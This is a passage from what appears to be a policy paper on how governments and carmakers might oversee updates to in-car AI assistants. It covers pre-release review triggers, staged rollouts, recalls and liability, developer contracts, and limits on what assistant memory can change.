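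AEGIS is a prototype that sets triggers for human review in advance. In a test with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the original version detected 72.3% of cases and one retrained version detected 70.2%. The retrained version was still above the fixed minimum, but the 2.1-point drop exceeded the permitted 1.5 points, so the system sent the model to clinicians for review. A carmaker could combine a minimum standard with a permitted drop in the same way. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative, and they deliberately created several of the failures in their tests.

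AEGIS also evaluates the version already in use separately from its proposed replacement. In one test, the replacement was unsafe and the released model was failing too, so a rollback would not have helped. A rollback can also do harm if it restores a security hole that the update closed. A company needs to be able to restore the old prompt or model without undoing unrelated fixes, and it needs a safe fallback, such as switching off the assistant's control of the car, for when no good version exists.

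The first drivers to get a change bear more of the risk, usually without knowing it. That may be acceptable for a new tone of voice but is much harder to accept for control of the headlights, so tests and interlocks should come before the first stage of the rollout.

### Relying on recalls and liability

A government can also let the company release updates without approval, order recalls when products prove unsafe, and make the company pay for injuries. This is close to how the United States treats car software today. This approach doesn't delay security fixes or require officials to predict what a language model will do. The company, which knows the most about the product, has a financial reason to test it.

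The objection to relying on liability is that legal action starts only after somebody is hurt or at least notices a danger, and that person must then connect the harm with the change. Liability works best for large, visible harm that people can trace to its cause. But a prompt edit that makes every conversation a little longer may contribute to crashes that police record simply as driver distraction. No single driver would have much of a case, and a regulator might see no pattern.

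Better records and mandatory incident reports would help with tracing. Requiring them would still let companies decide on each release, but it would mean regulating companies before any harm occurs. Some evidence from medicine also suggests that recalls are not a good substitute for checks before release. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 AI devices, those without information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This is only an association, and a manufacturer that publishes little evidence may be careless in other ways too.

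### When the carmaker does not control the model

Approval, change plans and staged releases work only if someone can hold a change back. A carmaker that rents a model from a developer may be unable to do so, because a developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to wait for one carmaker's tests.

A contract can solve part of this problem. The carmaker could ask for a fixed model version, several weeks' notice of a replacement, access to the new version for testing, and the right to keep the old one until the tests are done. It would need the same terms for the developer's prompts and filters. A large carmaker may get these terms, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract. The developer will also want exceptions for urgent security fixes, and should have them.

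If the law puts the whole duty on the carmaker, carmakers without bargaining power may have to drop the assistant or claim control they don't have. A regulator could instead require developers to give notice of changes and keep old versions available whenever their models operate vehicle functions. That would be fairer, but it would bring companies that have never made a car part under vehicle regulation. An assistant on the driver's phone is hard to govern under either rule because the carmaker may have no contract for it, though the car can still block commands from the phone.

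### Reviewing the five kinds of change

Each column of the table shows what one approach would require before release if a regulator relied on it alone.

| Change | Approve significant changes | Change plan | Interlocks | Staged release | Recalls and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) New vehicle function | Approval | Normally a new approval, outside the plan | Approval of the interlock if the function can be dangerous | A small group first | None |
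| (2) New model in the car | Approval if behavior changes significantly | Release if it passes the agreed tests | None | A small group first, with the old file kept | None |
| (3) New model on the server | The same as in the car | The same tests, if the developer gives notice | None | A few accounts first, with the old model kept running | None |
| (4) Edited system prompt or filter | Approval if behavior changes significantly | Agreed tests, and a new approval for a looser safety filter | None | A few accounts first, with a quick way back | None |
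| (5) Different retrieval or memory | Approval for an important new source, but not for each page | Tests for listed sources, with limits on what the assistant may remember | None | A few accounts first for a new source | None |

Updates that give the assistant control of a dangerous function are the easiest case, because every approach except recalls and liability requires some check before all drivers get them. The approaches differ most on new models and edited prompts. A regulator that cares mainly about crashes can exempt these changes from approval if the interlocks are good, but one that also wants to prevent bad advice, sexual remarks to children or distraction needs tests of the assistant's conversations.

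None of these approaches works well for changes that come from the assistant's memory. When a driver teaches the assistant a preference, its behavior changes without a release that an authority could approve or a company could roll out in stages. The practical choice is to limit in advance what a memory can affect. For example, a stored preference might change which cabin lamps go out, but never whether the assistant asks for confirmation before it unlocks a door.
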